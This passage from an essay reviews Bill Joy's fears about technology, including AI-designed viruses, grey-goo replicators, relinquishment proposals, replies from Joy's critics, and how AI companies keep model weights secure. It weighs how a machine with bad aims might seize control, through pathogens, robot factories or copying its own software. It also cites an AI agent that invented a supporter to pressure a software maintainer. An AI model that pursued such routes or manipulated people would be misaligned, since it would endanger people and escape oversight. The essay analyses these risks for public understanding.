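Genetic engineering offers such a machine another way to act physically, using material that already copies itself. Joy feared an engineered plague, for example. AI can now help with some of the design. In 2025 Brian Hie's group at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. The researchers had kept viruses that infect people out of the training data.

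An engineered pathogen would be more useful to a human attacker than to a machine seeking control. Someone would have to make and test it in a laboratory, and a plague would kill the workers the machine relied on. Killing everyone would be even harder, because people are spread across the world and some could isolate themselves. The danger would be greater if the machine had enough robots or assemblers to do without people.

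### Runaway replicators

Joy's most famous scenario was "grey goo", in which self-copying assemblers escape and consume the living world. Drexler's early figures were a billion atoms per replicator and a thousand seconds per copy. At that rate, a single replicator would need about 105 doublings, or 29 hours, to match the roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things.

Real replicators could not sustain that rate, because those in the middle of a crowd would run out of material and the rest would have to travel to find more. They would also give off heat. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, which might delay their detection, would need around 20 months.

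Drexler later argued that there was no good reason to build replicators. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) describes a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix. In a nanofactory, the small machines would be fixed in place like the robots in a car factory, and would be inert if removed. The machines would not need to move about, feed on natural materials or mutate. Phoenix and Drexler wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous replicator, but they worried more about ordinary weapons made with nanotechnology, which would be easier to build and more attractive to governments.

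In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) blamed the fear of grey goo on a misreading of his book, which had explained that sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials. But Joy quoted the same book's warning that dangerous replicators could easily be "too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop". Drexler's later work makes an accident much less likely, but does not rule out someone building such replicators on purpose.

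A machine with bad aims might have a motive to build replicators that people lack, which is to replace its human workers. Even so, a nanofactory that made robots would probably serve it better than grey goo. The machine's own software is the more immediate replicator. Joy thought that uncontrolled copying on a network could at worst disable a computer or bring down the network. He did not consider that the program being copied might be the intelligent machine he feared.

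### Giving up the research

Joy proposed "relinquishment", limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected defensive shields because they could be as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. Drexler had suggested protecting the living world with an immune system of nanomachines, but Joy objected that it might attack the living world itself.

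He modeled his proposal on the American decision to give up biological weapons and the international treaty that followed in 1972. He knew that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with so many commercial uses. He proposed inspections of laboratories and computer networks, new protection for trade secrets, and a code of ethics requiring scientists to report violations.

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a less encouraging example than Joy made it sound. He wanted a verification system like the one for those weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan to strengthen it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

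No country has given up any of the three technologies, but narrower limits have had more success. From 2014 to 2017, the United States stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza and related threats more dangerous. An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months on training the most powerful AI models, but no leading company stopped. Christiano's proposal is a narrow, temporary form of relinquishment that a company could justify as a way to protect its own secrets.

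In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), the computer scientist John Seely Brown and the historian Paul Duguid replied that Joy had looked at technology in isolation. They argued that laws, markets and protests shape technology as much as technology shapes society. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable until consumers and regulators turned against them. One company earned under $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the corn contaminated other supplies. Brown and Duguid also argued that a replicator depends on its environment, which people can change, just as they limit disease through sanitation.

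They were partly right about crops. Europe still grows very few modified ones, but the area planted worldwide rose from about 44 million hectares in 2000 to over 200 million in 2023. Public opposition affected where the technology spread but didn't stop it. Their doubts about AI have held up poorly. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old, and that robots' greatest handicap was their lack of a social life. But the agent that invented a supporter to put pressure on a software maintainer showed some social skill.

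Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that banning whole fields would drive them underground, where the least responsible people would control them. He preferred better defences and "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also favoured a design in which replicators cannot copy themselves without instructions from a secure central server. AI companies do something similar when they keep a model's weights on their own computers and let customers use it only over a network. This protection fails if someone steals the weights, and it doesn't apply to models whose developers publish the weights.

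Kurzweil used the computer virus as his test case for defence. He estimated that the harm viruses did was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers, and expected people to defend themselves even more vigorously against deadlier threats. The COVID-19 pandemic supports him only in part. Scientists designed a vaccine within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and authorising one took another 11 months, and millions of people died before most of the world had access. Building resilience, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend, would shorten such delays, but delays would be more dangerous with a self-improving machine because it could change its methods while people were still testing their defences.
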